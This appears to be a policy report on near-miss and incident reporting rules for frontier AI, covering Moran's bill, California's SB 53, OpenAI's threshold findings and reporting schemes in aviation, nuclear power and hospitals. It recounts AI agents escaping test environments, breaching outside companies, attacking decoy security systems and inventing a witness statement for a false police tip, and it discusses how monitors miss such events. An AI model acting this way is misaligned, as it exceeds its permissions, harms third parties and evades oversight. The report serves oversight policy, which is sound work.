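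The bill would give the Secretary 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary would have 30 days to pass on supplemental reports, in which developers add what they have learned since the initial report. The bill sets no deadline for passing on other initial reports. A press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists evidence that a model can improve itself as an example of what would require the 48-hour notice. Under the bill's text, such evidence would qualify only if the risk was imminent or ongoing.

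The bill would require a developer to update its report as it learned more, which SB 53 leaves optional. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence, so a developer that failed to report for a month could face up to $60 million in penalties. In return, the bill exempts reports from public disclosure and restricts their use against the developer in court or by regulators.

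The bill has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's legislation tracker entry, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the bills in a larger House package had reached the floor either, although a committee had approved eleven of them. Meanwhile, the White House is designing its own process. Hoefer reports that the White House task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of deciding how laboratories should notify federal officials of breaches and other incidents.

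### The bill applied to the 2026 cases

If the bill had been law and had covered the models involved, OpenAI would probably have had to report the first warning before the Hugging Face breach. Its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, so a report would have been due around 2 June, about 39 days before the breach began. OpenAI discovered the takeover of an internal system on 5 July and would have had to report it by 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

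OpenAI might have relied on the bill's exception for tests. The exception covers behaviour that arises solely because a test was meant to provoke it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. The exception would be hard to apply because OpenAI's test was meant to measure attacks on practice targets, not escapes from the test environment.

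Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the breach of Australia's Medicare portal to the Secretary of Commerce by 19 August, about three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The earlier report might not have helped the agency, because the bill does not require anyone to notify the victim.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In the post that Engadget quotes, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It described these as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information.

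The quoted proposal would require developers to look for certain conduct but would not add a duty to report it. If California adopted it without changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would have to watch for a breach like the one at Hugging Face but could still conclude that it had nothing to report. Monitoring would still help developers notice sooner what their agents have done.

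If legislators reused OpenAI's description to define what developers must report, the word "could" would extend the duty to some near-misses, because conduct that could get past a company's security includes attempts that fail. The wording does not specify how likely success must be. An agent that tries one common password on a stranger's server could conceivably get in, and so could an agent that has found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software, but many developers would report only the second.

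The description is also narrow because it requires both a third party and confidential information. It would exclude the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system on 5 July. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting round internal security controls, but that request, as quoted, is also about prevention.

The proposal could favour OpenAI in some ways. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the cost of monitoring could protect established developers from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be needed anyway. A reporting list alone would cost less, but a developer that did not monitor its models would often have nothing to report.

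### How OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety framework, has capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI commits itself not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. For cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of these things:

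- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI cannot test a model on every critical system in the world, so it has to infer the answer from smaller tests. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described three sets of results for its model GPT-6 Astra:

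1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have met the material in training.
2. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
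3. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Astra's success against a browser and an operating system is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but it does not directly show that Astra could attack "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge how far that success would carry over to other targets, and another developer might have wanted more evidence.

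OpenAI acknowledges this element of judgement in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Test results inform the decision, but it also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework's highest cyber tier is almost identical to the Critical level.

OpenAI told the public about a possible threshold crossing before it had confirmed it. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. When it confirmed the finding in September, it published the main results and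 promised more detail in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. SB 53 set no deadline for reporting the crossing to the state.

Under Moran's bill, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI reasonably believed that Astra had a reportable capability. If the results of 6 August were enough, the report would have been due by 13 August. If only the formal finding counted, OpenAI would have had until 8 September. The earlier date seems more likely, because the bill's test is whether a model "could materially enable or accelerate" serious attacks, which is a lower bar than Critical. Some models that OpenAI had rated only High might have been reportable too.

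### A finding about a model

The Hugging Face breach was an event in which agents took specific actions against a company on known dates, while the Astra designation was a finding about what a model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the breach. Reporting an event can help investigators find a cause or a victim. A finding has no victim, but reporting it gives a government time to test the model and warn the owners of systems it could attack.

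The most capable model may not be the one that misbehaves most. After the breach, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, in a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how either model would behave elsewhere. But a government told only about crossed capability thresholds would learn about Astra and might miss Sol's more worrying behaviour.

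### Events that nobody thought to list

The false police tip shows how a list can fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement, but Moran's bill covers deception of evaluators and operators, and the model deceived neither. Somebody else's spam filter stopped the tip, but the entry on lucky escapes would not help because it applies only to the kinds of event already on the list. The list would probably also miss the 20 visa applications, since the form was open to the public. A general near-miss duty would be more likely to cover both.

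A list written around hacking and weapons would not cover a blocked police tip. Defenders of a list could reasonably reply that the Secretary of Commerce doesn't need to hear about a single tip within seven days. But a model that invents a witness statement might also invent an emergency call, and the list would not cover that either.

The bill's last entry lets the Secretary add to the list, which partly solves the problem of new kinds of events. But making a regulation takes time, and a new entry would normally apply only to later events, so the government would learn of the first event of a new kind only if the developer reported it voluntarily. A broader clause covering "any event of similar seriousness" would apply immediately, but developers would again have to guess what it meant.

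Regular revision would keep the list closer to what models are doing, but Moran's bill sets no timetable for it. To revise the list well, the Secretary would also need to know about events it leaves out, so a mandatory list would still depend on a voluntary channel like the one NIST, NSA and CISA offer. Revision could also shorten the list. Hoefer points out that a body of reports can show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm.

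### High thresholds and fewer tests

SB 53 lets large developers define their own capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues explain that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and then checks their claims. But if a developer had to report every time a model crossed one of its own thresholds, it could avoid reporting by setting the thresholds high.

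A reporting duty tied to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would change whenever the company edited the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high". Astra has since reached the Critical level, so that threshold was not too high to matter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August. The company described the Critical cyber level in the same terms on 7 August and 1 September, and there is no sign that it tried to change the threshold so that Astra would not meet it.

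Developers already have a reason to prefer high thresholds, because crossing one commits them to expensive safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. A confidential report to the government would add little to that burden, unless the developer expected it to lead to regulation or bad publicity.

A regulator could remove the incentive by setting the thresholds itself. Moran's bill partly does this by describing the reportable capabilities in the law instead of referring to each company's framework. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would require developers' frameworks to meet minimum requirements, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A regulator would need enough expertise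 to write thresholds that testers could apply, and "materially enable" is not yet precise enough for testers to use.

Even a well-written threshold does not make a developer test for it. If a model can break into a well-protected system in 2% of attempts, testers who make 10 independent attempts have about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while testers who make 200 have about a 98% chance. If the duty to report starts with knowledge or reasonable belief, a careful developer is therefore much more likely to have to report the model than a careless one. Moran's bill would let the Secretary inspect a developer's records, but it does not require any particular tests.

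The bill's exception for tests could make this worse. It seems to cover only models that are not in production use, so a developer that tested a released model with decoys might have to report the model's attacks on them, while a developer that never ran the test would have nothing to report.

The law could instead start the reporting period when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has a listed capability. Skipping tests would then be a poor way to avoid a report, because a developer needs good evidence to rule a capability out. OpenAI used this standard for its 7 August announcement. However, the government would also receive reports about models that later turned out not to have the capability.

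## Whether a near-miss can be defined, and how many reports would follow

Under a general near-miss duty or a list of precursor events, someone at the developer has to decide whether an event fits the law's wording. Small differences in wording change the answer, and they also change how many reports an authority receives, because a developer may complete millions of agent runs and its monitors will flag many in which nothing went wrong.

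### Five wordings applied to six events

Legislators have at least five kinds of wording to choose from:

- Actual harm: the event caused harm of a listed kind. California's SB 53 mostly works this way, and so does the EU's AI Act, with a lower harm threshold.
- "Led or might have led" to harm: this adds events in which harm was possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls its own, similar definition "effects-based", because it looks at the outcome and not at what the model did.
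- Demonstrably increased risk: California's vetoed SB 1047 required an increase in the risk of a critical harm, brought about in one of four listed ways.
- Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident: this is the test for a near-miss in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). A law based on it would presumably cover control incidents too.
- Closed list: the developer reports only named events, here the ones in Representative Moran's bill.

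Three of the events to test them on happened in 2026: the Hugging Face breach, the malicious code that a project's maintainer rejected, and the 20 visa applications. The other three are invented.

- Blocked action: an agent tries to connect to an outside server, against its instructions. Its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs, refuses the connection.
- Simulated breach: testers ask an agent to repair software at a made-up company, and it breaks into a second made-up company that nobody mentioned. Both companies exist only in a simulation with no route to a real system.
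- Failed monitor: the software that watches a developer's agents stops working for six hours. Logs later show that the agents did nothing wrong in that time.

| Event | Actual harm | Led or might have led to harm | Demonstrably increased risk | Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No in California, arguable in the EU | Yes | Arguable | Yes, already a control incident | Yes |
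| Rejected code | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if "significant" | Probably |
| Visa applications | No | Doubtful | No | Yes, if "significant" | Probably not |
| Blocked action | No | Depends on what else stood in the way | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Simulated breach | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if "significant" | Depends on the exception for tests |
| Failed monitor | No | Doubtful | Possibly | Probably | No |

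The actual-harm wording covers one event at most, while the control-incident wording could cover all six. Most of the other cells are arguable.

It is doubtful whether the rejected code would meet the "demonstrably increased risk" standard, because SB 1047 was concerned with mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. A developer would have to know who used the open-source project, since malicious code might qualify in a tool that hospitals rely on but would not in a hobbyist's game.

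In the simulated breach, the model had the same skills and inclinations before the test as after it. The test revealed a risk without increasing it, so the breach would not count under a strict reading of SB 1047. The failed monitor reveals nothing about the agents but raises the risk for six hours, and SB 1047 listed the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as one of the four ways an incident could increase risk. The bill might therefore have covered a monitor outage during which nothing happened and missed an unprompted break-in that many engineers would find more worrying.

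Readers also tend to overlook the word "demonstrably". New York's bill, as it stood in 2025, required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk, but ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described it as covering "any potential risk of serious harm". That would be a much broader duty. Every frontier model carries some potential risk, so a developer that took the description literally would have to file reports continually.

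### "Foreseeable", "significant" and "outside an evaluation"

Whether a risk was foreseeable depends on what the operator should have expected. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design their controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator that has read this can hardly argue that it did not foresee an agent using a badly configured permission. The invoice agent's unnoticed ability to send payments could then be a near-miss before the agent used it. A lawyer might reply that a standing permission is not an "occurrence".

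The word "imminent" does little to narrow the definition, because a risk that is only foreseeable also qualifies. If legislators removed "foreseeable", the failed monitor would probably no longer be covered, since no agent was about to do anything. The blocked action would remain covered if the agent was still trying to get out when somebody noticed.

The visa applications show how careful people could disagree about whether an incident is "significant". The agencies give unauthorised communications or interactions with external parties as an example of a control incident, which favours counting the applications. But the agencies also say to judge severity by what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and these 20 incomplete forms had almost no effect because nobody processed them.

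Legislators could avoid the argument by replacing the adjective with two criteria that an engineer can check in the logs: whether the agent reached a system outside the operator's environment, and whether it copied, changed or submitted anything there. The visa applications would meet both criteria. So would some trivial events, such as an agent filling in a newsletter sign-up form by mistake, and the authority would have to accept reports of these or explicitly exclude them.

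An exemption for evaluations would affect the number of reports even more, because nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened in training or testing. A law that covered only events "outside an evaluation" would miss them. SB 53's exemption is much narrower, covering only deception that a test was designed to elicit. Some exemption is still sensible. In the decoy test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the runs that simulated the original benchmark. If every attempt needed its own report, 1,000 such runs would produce about 560 reports, and testers would have a reason to run fewer.

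A more useful dividing line is whether the agent could reach any real system. This would exempt the simulated breach but include the Hugging Face breach, even though it began in a test. The exemption would have to depend on the actual connection rather than the operator's belief about it, since Anthropic's test machines were online despite a statement in their prompts that they were offline.

### How many safeguards were left

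To decide whether an event might have led to harm, a developer has to imagine something else going wrong. None of the five wordings specifies how many further failures to imagine.

Suppose each remaining safeguard fails one time in ten and the failures are independent. With *k* safeguards left, the chance of harm is 0.1ᵏ, or 10% with one, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. The rejected code had perhaps one or two safeguards left, the maintainer and any checks that users ran themselves. The blocked action had at least two, the sandbox and the outside server's defences. The failed monitor would have led to harm only if an agent had misbehaved, escaped the sandbox and defeated somebody else's security. A law that covered only events one further failure away from harm might include the code and would exclude the other two events.

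Assuming that safeguards fail independently favors the developer, because an agent skilled enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next, as OpenAI's agents did on their way into Hugging Face. If the second safeguard fails half the time once the first has failed, the chance of harm with two left is 5% instead of 1%. The US nuclear regulator uses a probability threshold to decide what counts as a precursor, and engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of other valves. A sandbox's failure rate is harder to estimate this way because the agent may be searching for its weak point.

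A simpler test would be whether one of the operator's own controls stopped the agent. If so, the event could wait for a periodic summary. If only an outsider or luck prevented the harm, the operator had no safeguard left and should report at once. Under this test, operators would report the rejected code and the false police tip immediately and leave the blocked action for the summary. Moran's bill draws a similar line in its entry on lucky escapes, but only for the dangers the bill lists.

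This rule has a weakness, because an agent may attack the same sandbox thousands of times before getting through. A long run of blocked attempts should count as urgent even while the sandbox holds.

### A million runs a week

In a hypothetical example, a developer completes one million agent runs a week, ten of which contain a true near-miss. Its automated monitor catches 90% of the near-misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

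The monitor finds 9 of the 10 near-misses. It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 harmless runs, which is about 1,000. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real:

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the law made every alert reportable, this developer would file more than 52,000 reports a year, about 52,000 of them false alarms. False alarms would far outnumber true alerts because near-misses are rare. Catching all ten near-misses would add one true alert a week, while cutting the share of harmless runs wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alerts a week.

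No sensible law would require developers to report raw alerts. Suppose that a developer's staff read each alert, recognise 8 of the 9 true near-misses and mistakenly keep 20 false alarms, or 2% of the total. A quarter of the recognised near-misses and one of the 20 false alarms then pass a severity test.

| Stage | True near-misses | False alarms | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's alerts | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
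| After human review | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| After the severity test | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The regulator would receive about 156 reports a year from this developer, or 780 from five developers of the same size. A small team could read those. Without the severity test, the five developers would send about 7,300 reports a year, or 28 every working day. The developer would do most of the work. At ten minutes an alert, its staff would need about 168 hours a week to review them, which is roughly four full-time jobs.

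Real figures could be very different. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, its first scan, which looked for signs of internet access rather than misbehaviour, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Near-misses may also be far more common in some kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of Claude Mythos 5. At that rate, most alerts would be genuine, but hundreds of reports would describe the same fault. Filing one report per fault, with a count of the affected runs, would prevent this repetition.

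The filtering also means that the regulator hears about only two of the ten true near-misses. The monitor missed one, a tired reviewer may have dismissed another, and the severity test removed six that everybody agreed were real. The developer makes almost all of these decisions, so an authority would need a sample of the rejected alerts to check them. National Law Review notes that the US agencies want operators to preserve blocked actions and tool calls (the commands an agent sends to its software tools), as far as an investigation needs them. That advice applies to incidents, and a law would have to extend it to events that a reviewer dismissed.

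### Scoring severity

This calculation depends heavily on the severity test, but AI developers have no common one, and the US agencies leave each operator to devise its own. NIST's planned guidance on AI incidents might eventually provide a shared scale, but MeriTalk reports that NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

US cybersecurity officials already have a scale that could serve as a model. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes how it scores an incident in eight categories:

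- the effect on the organisation's functions;
- the activity observed;
- where in the system the activity took place;
- who was responsible;
- the effect on information;
- how hard recovery will be;
- how far other sectors depend on the victim;
- the potential impact.

The scorer multiplies each category's score by its weight and adds up the results to get a number from 0 to 100, which determines the incident's priority.

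A weighted average of this kind suits incidents better than near-misses. If all eight weights were equal, an event with the highest possible potential impact and zeros everywhere else would score 12.5 out of 100. A real near-miss would score some points for the activity observed, but it would still rank below many ordinary break-ins because several categories measure damage that did not happen. It is also hard to score who was responsible when no attacker was involved. A scale for near-misses would need to rate the worst plausible outcome and the number of safeguards left separately from the actual damage, so that a harmless result would not lower those ratings.

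In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, Conard (2024) notes that governments require companies to hand over data about cyber incidents, often without clear guidelines for using it. Conard proposes a severity scale partly to choose which data to collect. For AI, this would mean first deciding what a high score leads to, such as a call to the affected company within a day, and then asking developers only for the facts needed to calculate the score.

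### What California could do with the reports

Triage means sorting reports by urgency so that the most serious get attention first. Ziosi and colleagues say several early design choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years, including how to triage incident information, which companies the law should cover, and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be. They also expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, so a system that can handle a few reports a year may soon be inadequate.

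The Office of Emergency Services would sort the reports, but it has published little about its capacity to do so. The web page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of the office. Developers and the public can submit reports there in confidence. The page does not give the number of reports received or the number of staff who read them. One person with relevant knowledge, Michael Chen, has joined the office after working on the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford.

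The first official count may come with the office's annual summary of incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the summary as due on 1 January 2027. Even a precise count would be a poor guide to how many reports a wider law would produce, because SB 53 excludes most of what happened in 2026.

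California officials want the law to cover more incidents. Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters. The November announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises to expand incident reporting but does not define the new class of events. "Loss of control" could cover only agents that reach outside systems, or it could include every blocked action. In the illustration, the narrower definition would produce roughly a few reports a week and the broader one dozens.

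The November recommendations would also have licensed independent organisations assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. These assessors could check a developer's rejected alerts on the state's behalf, so the office would not have to collect them all. But their findings could also add to what the office has to read.

### Immediate reports and periodic summaries

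According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, incident reports are meant to help the state track severe or high-risk events and address them in time. A later summary is enough for tracking, but addressing an event usually requires an earlier report, because a weakness may still be unfixed or an affected company may not know that anything has happened.

OpenAI's first warning before the Hugging Face breach shows how much the timing of reports matters. Around 26 May, its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that event had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by 28 May under the 48-hour deadline that California's experts now recommend, or by 10 June under the current 15-day deadline. A summary of the second quarter could not have been complete until 30 June. It would have reached the state before the breach on 11 July only if OpenAI had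 sent it within about eleven days, and an official would then have had to notice the one line about the event.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries, but these cover only their assessments of risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the schedule as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the state. Legislators could add near-misses to these summaries without creating a new reporting system. They would probably need to fix the schedule, since a developer with many near-misses to report might prefer a longer one.

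Summaries have an advantage over single reports because they can include the uneventful runs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses for incident information, including discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. A single report may reveal a new risk, but an insurer needs a rate, as does an official evaluating a safety measure. If the developer in the illustration reported 8 confirmed near-misses per million runs in one quarter and 4 in the next, the authority would have some evidence of improvement.

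A report due within 48 hours may also be wrong, because it contains whatever the staff believe on the second day. Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation of the breaches it found in July. For most near-misses, nobody outside the company could use the information that quickly. A better arrangement is therefore an immediate report when an agent has reached a real outside system, or when only luck or an outsider prevented harm, and a quarterly summary of the rest.

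The summaries would still need careful reading. If a developer improved its monitor from catching 45% of near-misses to catching 90%, it would report twice as many even if its agents behaved exactly as before. An official who saw only the total might penalise the developer for improving its monitor. To prevent this, the developer could plant known examples of misbehaviour among its runs and report what share of them the monitor caught.

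## What near-miss reporting has achieved in other industries

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and hospital staff have reported near-misses for decades. Their reports have revealed many faults that the authorities did not know about, but few researchers have measured whether reporting reduces accidents. The most detailed evaluation cited here covered four American railway sites. It found good evidence of fewer derailments at one site, weaker evidence at two, and no effect at the fourth, where staff reported most.

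### How nine industries collect reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. The researchers chose industries with well-established systems, reviewed the literature on them, and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ. They then classified individual schemes along these dimensions in seven of the industries, leaving out workplace safety and health care because reporting there is too decentralised.

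The table below applies the seven dimensions to NASA's aviation scheme and California's SB 53.

| Dimension | NASA's aviation scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Tracking severe risks, with penalties for large developers |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, controllers and other individuals to NASA | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of event: safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
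| How far the danger has developed: from a hazard to actual harm | Hazards and near-misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it removes the name | The state |
| What follows a report | NASA publishes findings and alerts | The state reviews reports and publishes an annual summary |

The study found that schemes rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. Regulators usually run the mandatory schemes, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the ones meant for learning. Near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary, although according to the study they could be mandatory. It also reports a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-miss.

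Mandatory reporting generally applies to serious harm, and it can produce most of an authority's information. By one estimate, device manufacturers legally required to report file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Voluntary channels can add events and details that a mandatory scheme misses. Aviation's records of collisions with wildlife show the value of several sources. A central system supplied most reports, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

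The study therefore favours using both kinds of channel, but it compares designs without measuring how many accidents each prevents, and it includes no full cost-benefit analysis. Because it selected industries with robust systems, it shows more about how successful schemes work than about how often schemes fail.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

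The US aviation regulator launched a voluntary reporting programme the following April and soon asked NASA to run it. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. A pilot who accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and passes too close to another aircraft can send NASA an account. NASA stamps the time on the part of the form with her name and returns that part to her without keeping a copy. Before sharing the report, it removes any other details that could identify her or anyone else involved.

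The regulator may still learn of the error from another source, such as radar records. It can then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the regulator has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

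NASA's confidentiality protection for aviation safety reports does not cover crimes and accidents. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The Federal Aviation Administration says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of other reports.

NASA had received more than two million aviation safety reports by 2023. NASA says its analysts include pilots, retired air traffic controllers and retired mechanics. They can recognise a dangerous detail that a clerk might miss. According to the nine-industry study, the scheme has produced safety information unavailable elsewhere. But the number of reports does not show how many crashes they prevented. Flying also became safer because of better training, more reliable engines and systems that warn crews about terrain and other aircraft, and no comparable country had all of these improvements without reporting.

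The European Union makes much of this reporting compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, the pilot in the example would have to report within 72 hours a listed event that could pose a significant safety risk. Her airline would then have another 72 hours to notify the authority. If the airline found a risk, it would normally have to send the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and the final results within three months.

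EU law also requires channels for voluntary reports of events outside the list, and it restricts punishment for honest mistakes that the authorities learn about only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard for safety. The EU scheme shows that legislators can require near-miss reports and still protect the people who file them. For the same reasons as in the United States, it does not show that the duty to report caused Europe's low accident rate.

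### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. A misleading instrument reading made the operators think there was plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and its core was not damaged.

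The US nuclear regulator and the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. In February 1978 an engineer at the company warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, and proposed clearer instructions on when to leave the emergency supply running. The company had not sent those instructions to its customers by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

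The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. This time, nobody closed the second valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that neither the company nor the regulator had told other plants what operators should do.

Reporting had worked in 1977, in that the regulator and the designer knew about the event and at least one engineer understood the danger. But nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned the lesson. A duty to report near-misses would not have fixed this, though a duty to warn other plants might have. Still, the engineers of 1978 had many other reports to consider, and it is easier to pick out the decisive warning after an accident.

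After the accident, the regulator created an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry founded its own institute to share lessons among plants.

### Ranking events by the chance of core damage

US nuclear plants must send the regulator a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain events, some of which involve no damage. These include operating outside the plant's permitted technical limits and conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working. The report must explain the cause of the event, its possible consequences and what the plant is doing to prevent it from happening again. For more urgent events, the plant must also call the regulator within hours.

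The regulator's precursor programme, set up in 1979, screens these reports and estimates how close the serious ones came to core damage. Its main measure is the conditional probability that the remaining safeguards would also fail, given what had already happened.

Suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. In this simplified example, three more failures would lead to core damage:

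- the second generator fails, with a probability of 5%;
- a steam-driven pump that can cool the reactor without electricity fails, with a probability of 10%;
- staff fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 20%.

If these failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The regulator counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so this storm would be significant. If both generators had been available, the first would have had to fail too, and the probability would have been 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, so the storm would still be a precursor but not a significant one. Real calculations have many more branches and include faults that could disable both generators at once.

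The programme also assesses dangerous conditions that have not yet led to an event. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining in one place. The regulator estimated that this had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage. A scale based on actual damage would have scored the condition close to zero.

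This ranking helps officials decide what to investigate first, and over time it can show whether serious precursors are becoming rarer. It cannot show that reporting made them rarer, because plants also changed their equipment, training and procedures after 1979. The estimates also depend on the regulator's model of the plant, so a danger missing from the model will not affect them.

### Britain's list of dangerous occurrences

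In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 require employers to report certain dangerous occurrences even if nobody is hurt. The list includes the collapse of lifting equipment, machinery touching an overhead power line, and the accidental release of a biological agent likely to cause severe illness. Employers must notify the authorities without delay and send a report within 10 days.

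The entries are specific enough for a site manager to apply. For example, the collapse of a substantial part of a scaffold more than five metres high is reportable, so a manager can measure the scaffold instead of estimating what might have happened. Because the threshold is fixed, the collapse of a four-metre scaffold may go unreported, even if it narrowly missed someone.

Employers do not always comply with reporting rules, even when the rules are clear. Britain's workplace safety regulator estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. The reporting rate for dangerous occurrences, which the estimate does not cover, could be higher or lower. Some, such as a crane collapsing across a road, are hard to hide, but others, such as a machine touching a power line, may leave no injured worker to ask why nobody filed a report.

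### Hospitals

Hospitals collect huge numbers of reports about a very wide range of events, which is the opposite problem from a narrow list. England's former national system received more than two million reports a year. In one hospital study cited by the nine-industry study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near-misses for every harmful event.

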